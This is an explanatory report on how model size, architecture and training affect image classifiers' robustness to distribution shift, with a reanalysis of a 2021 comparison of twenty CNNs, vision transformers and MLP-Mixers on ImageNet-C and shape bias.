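# Model size, architecture and the robustness of image classifiers to distribution shift

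## Parameters, inductive bias and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "lighthouse". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the network's labels agree with the labels people gave to a large set of example pictures. In most academic work the examples come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Networks are usually tested on ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 similar photographs not used in training. The share a network labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

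The images a classifier meets in use are often blurred, obscured by snow, drawn by hand or taken from an odd angle. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on is called a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under such a shift, and a model that loses little is called robust. Someone choosing between two trained classifiers, without labelled examples of the images they will face, needs to know which properties predict how well each will do. Some researchers look first to size, because they think larger networks are more robust. Others look to architecture, the fixed layout of the network's arithmetic. Still others think that size and architecture matter mostly through their effect on clean accuracy (accuracy on unshifted images), and that the remaining differences come from training data and training procedure. Comparing these views requires clear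 definitions, because "size", "bias" and "robustness" each cover several different quantities.

### What a parameter count leaves out

A parameter is a learned weight, a number that the network multiplies by an intermediate value and adjusts during training. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) lists 7 million parameters for GoogLeNet, 138 million for VGG-16 and 26 million for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers commonly use for comparison. GoogLeNet has about a twentieth of VGG-16's parameters but labels 71.7% of the validation images correctly, compared with 69.6% for VGG-16, so parameter count is not a direct measure of a network's ability.

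A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. If the first layer of a network produces 64 values at every pixel position, it has 3,211,264 outputs.

- In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. That makes 150,528 × 3,211,264, about 483 billion weights.
- Now let each output depend only on the 3 by 3 block of pixels around its position, which holds 27 numbers. The layer needs 27 × 3,211,264 weights, about 87 million. This restriction is locality.
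- Finally, make the same weights serve at every position. There are then 64 small filters of 27 weights each, 1,728 in all. This is weight sharing.

A layer with both restrictions is a convolutional layer. (The sums leave out one additive constant per filter, which the field, unhelpfully, also calls a bias.)

Weight sharing divided the parameter count by 50,176 but did not reduce the number of multiplications. The convolutional layer still performs 27 multiplications for each output, or about 87 million per image, the same as the unshared version. Compute, the amount of arithmetic a network does to label one image, is therefore separate from parameter count, and a network can be low in one and high in the other.

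The range of functions a network can represent is also distinct from its parameter count. A fully connected layer can reproduce a convolutional one by setting nearly all its weights to zero and repeating the rest, but a convolutional layer cannot reproduce an arbitrary fully connected one, so in this case more parameters give a wider range. More parameters do not always have this effect. Two linear layers of a million weights each, with no nonlinearity between them, can compute only what a single such layer could. Even when a function is within a network's range, training may never find it.

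### Locality, weight sharing and attention

An inductive bias is an assumption built into the architecture that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. A convolutional network, or CNN, is a stack of layers with two such biases. Locality is the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and weight sharing is the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in every other part. Both assumptions hold for most photographs, and a CNN does not have to learn them from examples. Each layer combines the outputs of the one below, so a value's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, grows with depth.

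A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch takes in information from all the others through attention, which uses the contents of two patches to compute how much one should contribute to the other. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore interact in the first layer. Attention itself does not mark which patches are neighbours, so the network receives a code for each patch's position as an extra input. In the original design, it must learn this code from data.

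This is why researchers say that a vision transformer has a weaker inductive bias than a CNN. It has to learn more from the training images. It still has some locality and a good deal of weight sharing, because a patch is a block of adjacent pixels and the same weights process every patch. Some designs add more inductive bias, such as the Swin Transformer, which Morrison and colleagues describe as computing attention inside windows of patches and shifting the windows between layers. Comparing transformers with CNNs therefore means comparing two families that overlap.

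An architectural constraint can limit what evidence a network is able to use. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested BagNets, which are ResNet-50s with a cap on the receptive field, so that no local feature depends on more than a small square of pixels. With a cap of 9 by 9 pixels, the network placed the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The group then retrained both on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which the style of a randomly chosen painting replaces the texture of each photograph. The ordinary network reached 79.0% and the BagNet 10.0%. Retraining could not make up for the cap, because the outline of a whole animal does not fit into a 9 by 9 square.

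### A constraint and a preference

Papers also use "inductive bias" to mean a trained model's preference for shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. Morrison and colleagues write of inductive biases "such as shape bias and texture bias", and the subtitle of their paper uses the term in the same way. But this preference results partly from the training images and procedure, whereas a constraint such as locality is present before training begins.

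A companion result to the BagNet experiment shows that training data can change a model's preference for shape or texture while its architecture, and so its inductive bias in the strict sense, stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture once on ImageNet and once on Stylized-ImageNet, then tested both models on pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. Among the pictures that each model assigned to one of those two classes, the ImageNet model chose the shape class 22% of the time and the Stylized-ImageNet model 81%.

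If a study finds that vision transformers favour shape more often than CNNs and also cope better with noise, the difference may not reflect their inductive biases, since the models could have learned from different images under different training recipes (the optimiser, schedule, length of training and data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images). In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith distinguished a network's inductive biases from the preferences it shows after training. They trained AlexNet, the CNN that began the current era in 2012, and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the target. Both networks learned the large shape at least as accurately as the small one. From this result, they attributed the texture preference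 of ImageNet models to training on ImageNet rather than to the inductive biases of CNNs.

### Artificial corruptions: ImageNet-C

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide tests of robustness into those with synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, and those with natural shifts, where the images are unaltered.

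The main synthetic test is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so a model is tested on 75 altered copies of the validation set. The benchmark's rules prohibit training on these corruptions. Four extra corruptions, including speckle noise, are provided for tuning, and some later studies include them and report results on all 19.

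The summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. Write E(s,c) for the percentage of images a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for the percentage that AlexNet gets wrong. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others: fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, and without some adjustment the hard corruptions would dominate the average.

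Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100% of images at the five severities of some corruption, a total of 450, and a newer model misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, a total of 350. The newer model's corruption error is 350/450, or 78%. This figure is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, but readers easily mistake it for an error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7%, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Scores can exceed 100%, and SqueezeNet, a CNN designed to be small, scored 104.4%.

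The newer model in the example may simply be more accurate on all images, clean or corrupted. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error before dividing. Say the new model errs on 24% of clean images and AlexNet on 44%. Subtracting these at each of the five severities leaves 350 − 120 = 230 for the new model and 450 − 220 = 230 for AlexNet, a relative corruption error of exactly 100%. The new model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error by as many percentage points as it raises AlexNet's. ResNet-50's measured relative mCE was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the two.

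Not everyone computes mCE this way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both a plain average of the error rates and the AlexNet-normalised score, and takes its AlexNet figures from another group's pipeline. Morrison and colleagues omit the AlexNet division and use only severities 2 and 5, which gives ResNet-50 an "mCE" of 65.54% instead of 76.7%. That difference comes from the calculation, not the network. mCE scores can be compared safely only within a paper or between papers shown to have used the same method.

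### Unaltered images: five natural tests

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, repeating the original process as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions for paid labellers. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, far more than the roughly one point that sampling error could explain in a test of this size. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, so a slight difference in how people select images can apparently change accuracy by about ten percentage points.

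To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and kept only those that two ResNet-50s both misclassified and gave at most 15% confidence in the true class. People then selected clear pictures of single objects. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, a step that limited repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the manual selection left 80. The finished set has 7,500 images. The group estimated human accuracy at about 90%, while a DenseNet-121, a CNN not used in the filtering, scored about 2%.

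A ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by construction, because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while above that point scores climb steeply. A vision transformer that beats a ResNet-50 on this test makes different mistakes, but the size of its lead is weak evidence about which architecture is more robust.

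Two further datasets change how objects are depicted. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and plush toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings, so its training set contains few such images. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. A standard ResNet-50 tested by Hermann and colleagues scored 76.6% on the validation set and 22.4% on the sketches.

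Whether ImageNet-R is a distribution shift depends on the training set. "The Many Faces of Robustness", which introduced ImageNet-R, points out that Instagram is full of renditions, so a model pretrained on a billion Instagram images has had training on renditions that an ImageNet model lacks. The same test can therefore be a shift for one model but not for another, which complicates comparisons between architectures trained on different datasets.

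ObjectNet varies the scene but not the visual style of its images. Crowd workers took its photographs with controls for background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. Taori and colleagues mention doubts about the quality of some labels, but report that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after accounting for them.

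These tests rank models differently, so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it names the test. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) introduced another test set, ImageNet-D, made of clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles, and compared its ranking of a range of models with the rankings from older tests. The agreement was 0.73 with ImageNet-R and 0.54 with ImageNet-C, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

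### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Cue-conflict images measure whether a model relies on shape or texture, and a high score on them does not by itself show that the model is robust. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. Each image combines the outline of one class with the texture of a different one, such as a cat with elephant skin, and the classes come from 16 everyday categories, including car, clock and bear. Four standard CNNs had labelled all the source pictures correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image could not come from a failure to recognise its sources.

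Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In the tests of Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 named the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The formula excludes the remaining 39.9% of its answers, which matched neither cue, and this exclusion is one source of later disputes over the score. Human observers in the original study had a shape bias of 95.9%.

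The number also varies between papers by more than its decimal places imply. For ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s, Geirhos and colleagues report 22.1%, Hermann and colleagues 19.5% and Morrison and colleagues 26.17%. A difference of three or four points between models from separate papers is within that spread.

### Effective robustness

A model's raw score on any of the shifted tests depends on both how good the model is in general and how well it withstands the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the clean test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

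Comparing the drops is one remedy, and relative mCE works in that spirit. It has a weakness, which is that the typical drop itself depends on clean accuracy. Effective robustness deals with this by asking how a model compares with others of the same clean accuracy. One first fits a curve β through many ordinary models, giving the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy, and then computes

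effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits well: expected new accuracy = 1.11 × clean accuracy − 20.2, in percentage points. The line predicts 68.6% for imaginary model A and 79.7% for B, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points. (The line is an extrapolation at B's 90% clean accuracy, since the best model in their fit had 82.9%, and the later study fits its curve on a transformed scale.) Real models tend to fall much closer to the line. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had 78.3% clean accuracy and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 66.7%, which leaves an effective robustness of 0.3 points, well inside the sampling error.

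A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images carry tiny perturbations chosen to cause mistakes. On a test that takes the worst frame from each short video clip, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50 they started from. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy so much that a mediocre result on the frames was still better than clean accuracy would predict. Someone who only wants the most correct labels under the shift should pick B over A and ignore effective robustness. The measure is for finding out whether a design or training method does anything beyond raising accuracy in general.

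### Two senses of "predicts"

The difference between the buyer and the designer also separates two kinds of claims about size and architecture. "Parameter count predicts robustness" can mean that, among published models, those with more parameters tend to do better under shift. This correlation is all the buyer needs, provided the two models on offer resemble the published ones. The natural evidence for it is a large collection of models, such as the 204 that Taori and colleagues evaluated under 213 test conditions.

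It can also mean that enlarging a network, with nothing else changed, would make it more robust. This causal claim is the one that matters to someone designing a network, but a collection of published models is poor evidence for it because the larger ones tend to be newer, with better training recipes and more data. Research on shape bias shows how a correlation can be mistaken for a cause. Training on stylised images increases both shape bias and robustness to corruption, and many readers concluded that the first caused the second. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, replied that the joint increase "only establishes a correlation". They then increased shape bias by training on edge maps instead, and found no consistent gain in corruption robustness.

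Causal claims about architecture require comparing models with roughly equal parameter counts, data, training recipes or clean accuracy. Matching all of these is rarely possible. Adding layers increases both parameters and compute, usually raises clean accuracy and may require a different recipe. A CNN and a transformer with the same parameter count generally differ in compute, and a recipe tuned for one may handicap the other. Researchers therefore have to choose what to match, and two careful studies of the same two architectures can disagree because they chose differently.

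## A comparison of twenty pretrained models

One way to compare the effects of size and architecture is to download a range of trained models and run the same tests on all of them. Morrison and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, did this in June 2021, when vision transformers were still new. They claim in their abstract that vision transformers are "inherently more robust" to corruptions than ResNet-50 and a third kind of network, the MLP-Mixer, and that transformers with a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters have more shape bias. They presented this short study as a workshop poster at ICML, a large machine learning conference, but they report size, clean accuracy, mCE and shape bias for every model, so readers can check the claims.

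### The models and the tests

The four CNNs were AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the same four that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The fourteen transformers came from four families:

- ViT, the original vision transformer (two models).
- DeiT, which adds training strategies that let a ViT learn well from ImageNet alone (six models). Three of the six also learned by distillation, in which a network trains to reproduce the outputs of another network.
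- CaiT, which adds layers devoted to collecting information from the patches for the final label (two models).
- Swin, which computes attention inside shifting windows (four models).

The remaining two were MLP-Mixers, which alternate between a small fully connected network that processes each patch separately and another that combines information across patches. They use neither convolution nor attention.

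The group measured corruption robustness on all nineteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 2 and 5, which they took to represent the full range. They measured shape bias on the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

Their mCE figures only make sense as the plain average of the error rates at corruption severities 2 and 5. The printed formula instead subtracts the error at severity 5 from the error at severity 2, which gives a negative number for any model that does worse as the corruption gets stronger. The accompanying text describes a sum, but AlexNet's mCE of 83.18 would then mean an average error of 41.59% on corrupted photographs, lower than its 43.56% error on clean ones. If mCE is an average, subtracting a model's clean error from it gives the percentage points of error that corruption adds, which the table below includes as an extra column.

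| Model | Parameters (M) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Error added by corruption (points) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 | 56.44 | 83.18 | 39.62 | 29.80 |
| GoogLeNet | 7 | 71.70 | 68.82 | 40.52 | 28.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.02 | 65.54 | 41.56 | 26.17 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 69.63 | 75.10 | 44.73 | 16.12 |
| Mixer-Base | 60 | 72.53 | 65.54 | 38.07 | 36.90 |
| Mixer-Large | 208 | 68.25 | 69.65 | 37.90 | 38.64 |
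| ViT-Base | 86 | 75.73 | 58.55 | 34.28 | 49.10 |
| ViT-Large | 304 | 79.16 | 49.02 | 28.18 | 55.35 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | 71.92 | 60.08 | 32.00 | 29.37 |
| DeiT-Tiny, distilled | 6 | 74.38 | 57.45 | 31.83 | 31.06 |
| DeiT-Small | 22 | 79.68 | 47.79 | 27.47 | 38.26 |
| DeiT-Small, distilled | 22 | 81.05 | 46.25 | 27.30 | 36.65 |
| DeiT-Base | 86 | 81.84 | 42.30 | 24.14 | 42.32 |
| DeiT-Base, distilled | 87 | 83.16 | 41.19 | 24.35 | 39.62 |
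| CaiT-XXS24 | 11 | 78.38 | 49.28 | 27.66 | 34.24 |
| CaiT-S24 | 47 | 83.28 | 40.59 | 23.87 | 38.65 |
| Swin-Tiny | 28 | 80.85 | 50.70 | 31.55 | 25.21 |
| Swin-Small | 50 | 82.96 | 45.51 | 28.47 | 27.43 |
| Swin-Base | 88 | 84.90 | 38.52 | 23.42 | 36.39 |
| Swin-Large | 197 | 85.92 | 34.63 | 20.55 | 40.20 |

All fourteen transformers have a lower mCE than any CNN or Mixer. Morrison and colleagues report "a general inverse relationship" between shape bias and mCE, so models with more shape bias tend to make fewer errors on corrupted images. They see no relationship between the number of parameters and either score.

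### Parameter count, accuracy and the two scores

Morrison and colleagues published no correlation coefficients, so the ones below were calculated for this report from their figures. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. It is +1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. A lower mCE means greater robustness, so a quantity that correlates negatively with mCE tends to be higher in more robust models.

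| Quantities compared | All twenty models | Transformers only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and mCE | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Clean accuracy and mCE | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| Parameters and shape bias | +0.48 | +0.66 |
| Shape bias and mCE | −0.48 | −0.29 |

Across all twenty models, parameter count is only weakly related to mCE, as the group says, but there is a moderate trend among the transformers. AlexNet, VGG-16 and the two Mixers cancel most of this trend in the full set because they all have at least 60 million parameters and do badly on corrupted images. AlexNet and VGG-16 keep most of their weights in a few fully connected layers at the end, so their large parameter counts have little to do with how they process the image.

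The statement about shape bias is harder to defend. Parameter count correlates with shape bias exactly as strongly as shape bias does with mCE, yet the group reports no relationship in the first case and a relationship in the second. Both correlations are borderline. With twenty independent models, chance alone would give a correlation beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty, and these models are not independent, since six of them are DeiTs. Removing VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and the lowest shape bias in the table, raises the correlation between parameter count and shape bias to +0.64.

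Models with higher clean accuracy almost always have lower mCE. This is partly because ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the photographs used to measure clean accuracy, and a model that cannot recognise the original will rarely recognise the copy. Subtracting each model's clean error from its error on the corrupted images removes much of that overlap, but the difference still has a correlation of −0.89 with clean accuracy. More accurate models therefore tend to lose fewer percentage points of accuracy when images are corrupted.

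The clean accuracies for GoogLeNet and VGG-16 look swapped. The table gives GoogLeNet 71.70% and VGG-16 69.63%, while PyTorch's *torchvision.models*, the documentation for a standard collection of trained networks, lists 69.78% for GoogLeNet and 71.59% for VGG-16. The documentation's figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 match the table to about a tenth of a point. VGG-16 is therefore probably the more accurate of the two, although its lead of under two points is small for a model with twenty times the parameters. Swapping the two values leaves the correlation between clean accuracy and mCE at −0.97.

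### Larger models within each family

Comparing models of the same design removes many of the differences that complicate a comparison of all twenty. As the undistilled DeiTs grow from 5 to 22 to 86 million parameters, their mCE falls from 60.08 to 47.79 to 42.30, and their shape bias rises from 29.37% to 38.26% to 42.32%. The four Swins also improve on both scores with each increase in size. Across the transformer and Mixer families, with the distilled DeiTs counted as a separate series, shape bias rises in all ten steps from one size to the next, and mCE falls in nine.

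The exception is the Mixer, whose large version has both lower clean accuracy and a higher mCE than the base version. A larger ViT can also be less accurate than a smaller one when it has too little training data. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin et al., 2021) lists clean accuracies of 77.9% for ViT-Base and 76.5% for ViT-Large when both are trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. After pretraining on ImageNet-22K, which has 14.2 million images in 22,000 classes, the large model is more accurate, at 85.2% compared with 84.0% for the base model.

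Pretraining data also complicates comparisons within the Swin series. The *Swin Transformer* documentation page of MMClassification, a library of image classifiers, lists the weights that the Swin group released. At the standard input size, Swin-Tiny and Swin-Small are available only in versions trained on ImageNet alone, and Swin-Large only in a version pretrained on ImageNet-22K. Swin-Base is available in both versions, with a clean accuracy of 83.42% when trained on ImageNet alone and 85.16% when pretrained on ImageNet-22K. Morrison and colleagues measured 84.90% for Swin-Base, so they almost certainly tested the pretrained version.

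Swin-Base therefore had a training set roughly eleven times as large as Swin-Small's, and it also had more parameters (88 million compared with 50 million). The scores change most between these two models. Shape bias rises by 9.0 points, compared with 2.2 at the step before and 3.8 at the step after, and mCE falls by 7.0 points, compared with 5.2 and 3.9. It is impossible to tell from these models how much of the jump comes from size. The undistilled DeiTs are better evidence for an effect of size, though there are only three of them.

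The CNNs show no comparable pattern, but they are four different designs rather than one design at four sizes. GoogLeNet beats VGG-16 on both scores with a twentieth of its parameters. AlexNet has the highest shape bias of the four CNNs and the worst mCE of all twenty models. Swin-Tiny, a transformer with 28 million parameters, has less shape bias than ResNet-50 but an mCE almost 15 points lower.

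### The transformer with a fifth of the parameters

The claim about small transformers rests mainly on DeiT-Tiny, which has 5 million parameters and a shape bias of 29.37%, against 26 million and 26.17% for ResNet-50. The gap is 3.2 points. To see whether a gap of this size could be sampling noise, suppose that all 1,280 images counted towards both scores and that the two sets of answers were independent samples. The standard error of the difference would be

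√(0.2937 × 0.7063 / 1280 + 0.2617 × 0.7383 / 1280) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The gap is about 1.8 of these standard errors, just short of the two that researchers usually require. The first assumption is also generous, because shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. If about 60% of the images counted, as they did for the ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues tested, the gap would shrink to 1.4 standard errors. The second assumption could err in the other direction, because both models saw the same images and an image-by-image comparison might be more sensitive. That comparison would require the individual answers, not just the published percentages.

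The evidence is somewhat stronger for the distilled DeiT-Tiny. It has 6 million parameters and a shape bias of 31.06%, which is 2.7 standard errors above ResNet-50 on the generous assumptions and 2.1 if only 60% of the images counted. None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs or laboratories. Three groups' measurements of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s differ by almost seven percentage points, which is more than either gap.

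GoogLeNet, a CNN with 7 million parameters, also has a slightly higher shape bias than ResNet-50, though it is only about a quarter of the size. The comparison between ResNet-50 and DeiT-Tiny is therefore weak evidence that attention is responsible for DeiT-Tiny's higher shape bias.

The difference in mCE between the same two models is much more reliable. DeiT-Tiny scores 60.08 and ResNet-50 scores 65.54, and each figure averages errors across well over a million altered photographs, so sampling noise is negligible. DeiT-Tiny has the lower mCE even though its clean accuracy is four points below ResNet-50's.

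DeiT-Tiny, like other ViTs, has weaker built-in spatial assumptions than ResNet-50, so it must learn more about spatial structure from examples. Liu and colleagues write that ViT and DeiT "abandon translation invariance", the property of giving the same answer when an object moves. If architecture explains DeiT-Tiny's lower mCE, the cause is its fewer spatial constraints or attention itself.

### Recipes, data and image preparation

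Morrison and colleagues tested models as other laboratories had released them. Ten of the twenty came from the software library timm. The Mixer weights came from Google and the CaiT weights from Facebook, according to a copy of timm's changelog hosted by openEuler. The laboratories had trained their models in different ways, and the comparison does not control for these differences.

The Swin recipe shows how extensively these models were trained. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) and took most of their augmentation from DeiT. They blended pairs of images, pasted pieces of one image into another, erased random rectangles and applied RandAugment, which alters each image in randomly chosen ways. RandAugment normally includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. Larger Swins skipped more of their layers at random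 during training, so the recipe also varied with model size.

The ResNet-50 in the comparison was trained with an older, simpler recipe. Its clean accuracy of 76.02% is close to the 76.13% of the original torchvision weights. A later copy of the torchvision documentation on DagsHub lists new weights for the same architecture at 80.86%. Better training alone therefore added almost five points and brought ResNet-50 level with Swin-Tiny in clean accuracy. These figures don't show whether it would also have closed the gap in mCE.

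Differences in data also affect how earlier work should be read. Morrison and colleagues cite *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2021) for the finding that ViTs are at least as robust to corruptions as ResNets, but that paper's abstract limits the finding to ViTs pretrained on enough data. Later that year, *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2021) questioned the general conclusion that transformers owe their advantage to intrinsic properties, and drew attention to how the CNNs in such comparisons are pretrained and fine-tuned.

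There are also signs that the images were prepared incorrectly for some models. MMClassification's *MLP-Mixer* lists clean accuracies of 76.68% and 72.34% for the two Mixers, using weights from timm. Morrison and colleagues measured 72.53% and 68.25%, both about four points lower. Their ViT-Base scored 75.73%, while *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports 81.43% for a ViT of the same size class. One possible cause is that the ViTs and Mixers received pixel values on a different scale from the one used in training.

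If so, the finding that Mixers do no better than CNNs is doubtful. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* found that ViTs and Mixers tend to withstand corruption better than CNNs of similar clean accuracy. In its clearest example, ViT-Base and a ResNet-50 trained with extra images have almost the same clean accuracy (81.43% and 81.18%), but the ViT classifies 58.85% of the corrupted images correctly and the ResNet 52.03%.

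DeiT-Small and Swin-Tiny are much better matched than the headline pair. They have 22 and 28 million parameters and clean accuracies of 79.68% and 80.85%, and both were trained only on ImageNet with largely the same recipe. The main difference is that Swin restricts attention to local windows. DeiT-Small has the lower mCE, 47.79 against 50.70, and its shape bias is 13 points higher, a gap of about seven standard errors under the same generous assumptions as before.

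Swin-Large's first place is more likely due to its 197 million parameters and larger training set than to its shifting windows, which Morrison and colleagues say give a more global representation of the image. Ordinary attention already connects every patch with every other, and the Swins without extra pretraining data have a higher mCE than DeiTs or CaiTs of similar size.

### Three readings of the table

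Within families, nine of ten steps to a larger model lower the mCE, but differences between designs obscure this pattern when all twenty models are ranked together. It is reasonable to conclude that size matters most for DeiT, but not for the Mixers. In the Swin series, some of the improvement that seems to come from size is due to the extra data.

The strongest evidence for an effect of architecture is the error added by corruption, which is 20.6 to 34.3 points for the transformers and 37.9 to 44.7 points for the other models. Clean accuracy cannot explain this gap, since DeiT-Tiny is about as accurate on clean images as GoogLeNet and VGG-16 but has an mCE at least 8.7 points lower than either. But nearly every transformer whose recipe is known was trained with heavier augmentation than the CNNs, so the gap could instead be an effect of training. The comparison therefore doesn't support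 the word "inherently" in the abstract.

The third view is that clean accuracy explains most of the differences in robustness and training explains the rest. The correlation of −0.97 supports the first part. The Swin jump supports the second, as does distillation, which lowered the mCE of all three DeiT sizes while leaving the design almost unchanged. Distillation also lowered shape bias in two of the three sizes, so robustness can improve without an increase in shape bias. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) later compared 48 ResNet-50s trained by different methods and found that shape bias and similar preferences were not enough to predict how well a model generalises. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still cites this result in its account of corruption robustness.

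The matched pair is the hardest result to explain under the third view, because the slightly less accurate model is more robust even though the recipe and data are nearly the same. But this is only one pair of transformers, so it provides no direct evidence about CNNs. Separating the effects of architecture and training for CNNs requires training a ResNet and a DeiT of similar size on the same images with the same recipe, which several groups later did.

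## The view that larger models are more robust

In the comparison by Morrison and colleagues, nearly every step to a larger network of the same design lowered the error on corrupted images. Researchers who consider size the most important factor treat this as the general rule, and expect a larger network to beat a smaller one of the same design on almost any test of distribution shift, provided that both had the same training. On this view, anyone who can run a larger network should use one and worry less about the choice of design.

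There are two common explanations for why larger models might be more robust. A larger network may learn a richer set of features, so that when blur hides the texture of an animal's fur, for example, the network can still use the animal's outline. It may also make better use of a large dataset, because a small network reaches the limit of what it can learn from additional images sooner. Researchers have tested the dataset explanation directly, but the evidence for richer features is less direct.

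### Early results on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mean corruption error (mCE) fell as architectures improved. But ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than AlexNet with less than half as many parameters, so the trend shows that newer designs did better, not that larger models did.

Many of the later models were worse than AlexNet by relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher clean accuracy explained most of the progress. In an earlier version of their study, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they went further and suggested that robustness itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

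Relative mCE may penalize accurate models too heavily. AlexNet misclassifies about 44% of clean images, so corruption can add at most about 56 points of error, compared with about 76 for ResNet-50. When a corruption is so strong that both networks fail on nearly every image, the more accurate network necessarily shows the larger drop. A fair test of size would compare networks of the same design trained on the same images, which these early results don't do.

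### Varying size and data together

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021) at Google compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3 in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. ResNet-101x3 has about twice as many layers, each three times as wide. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights in most layers by nine, because each layer has three times as many filters and each filter takes three times as many inputs. The larger network therefore has well over ten times as many parameters.

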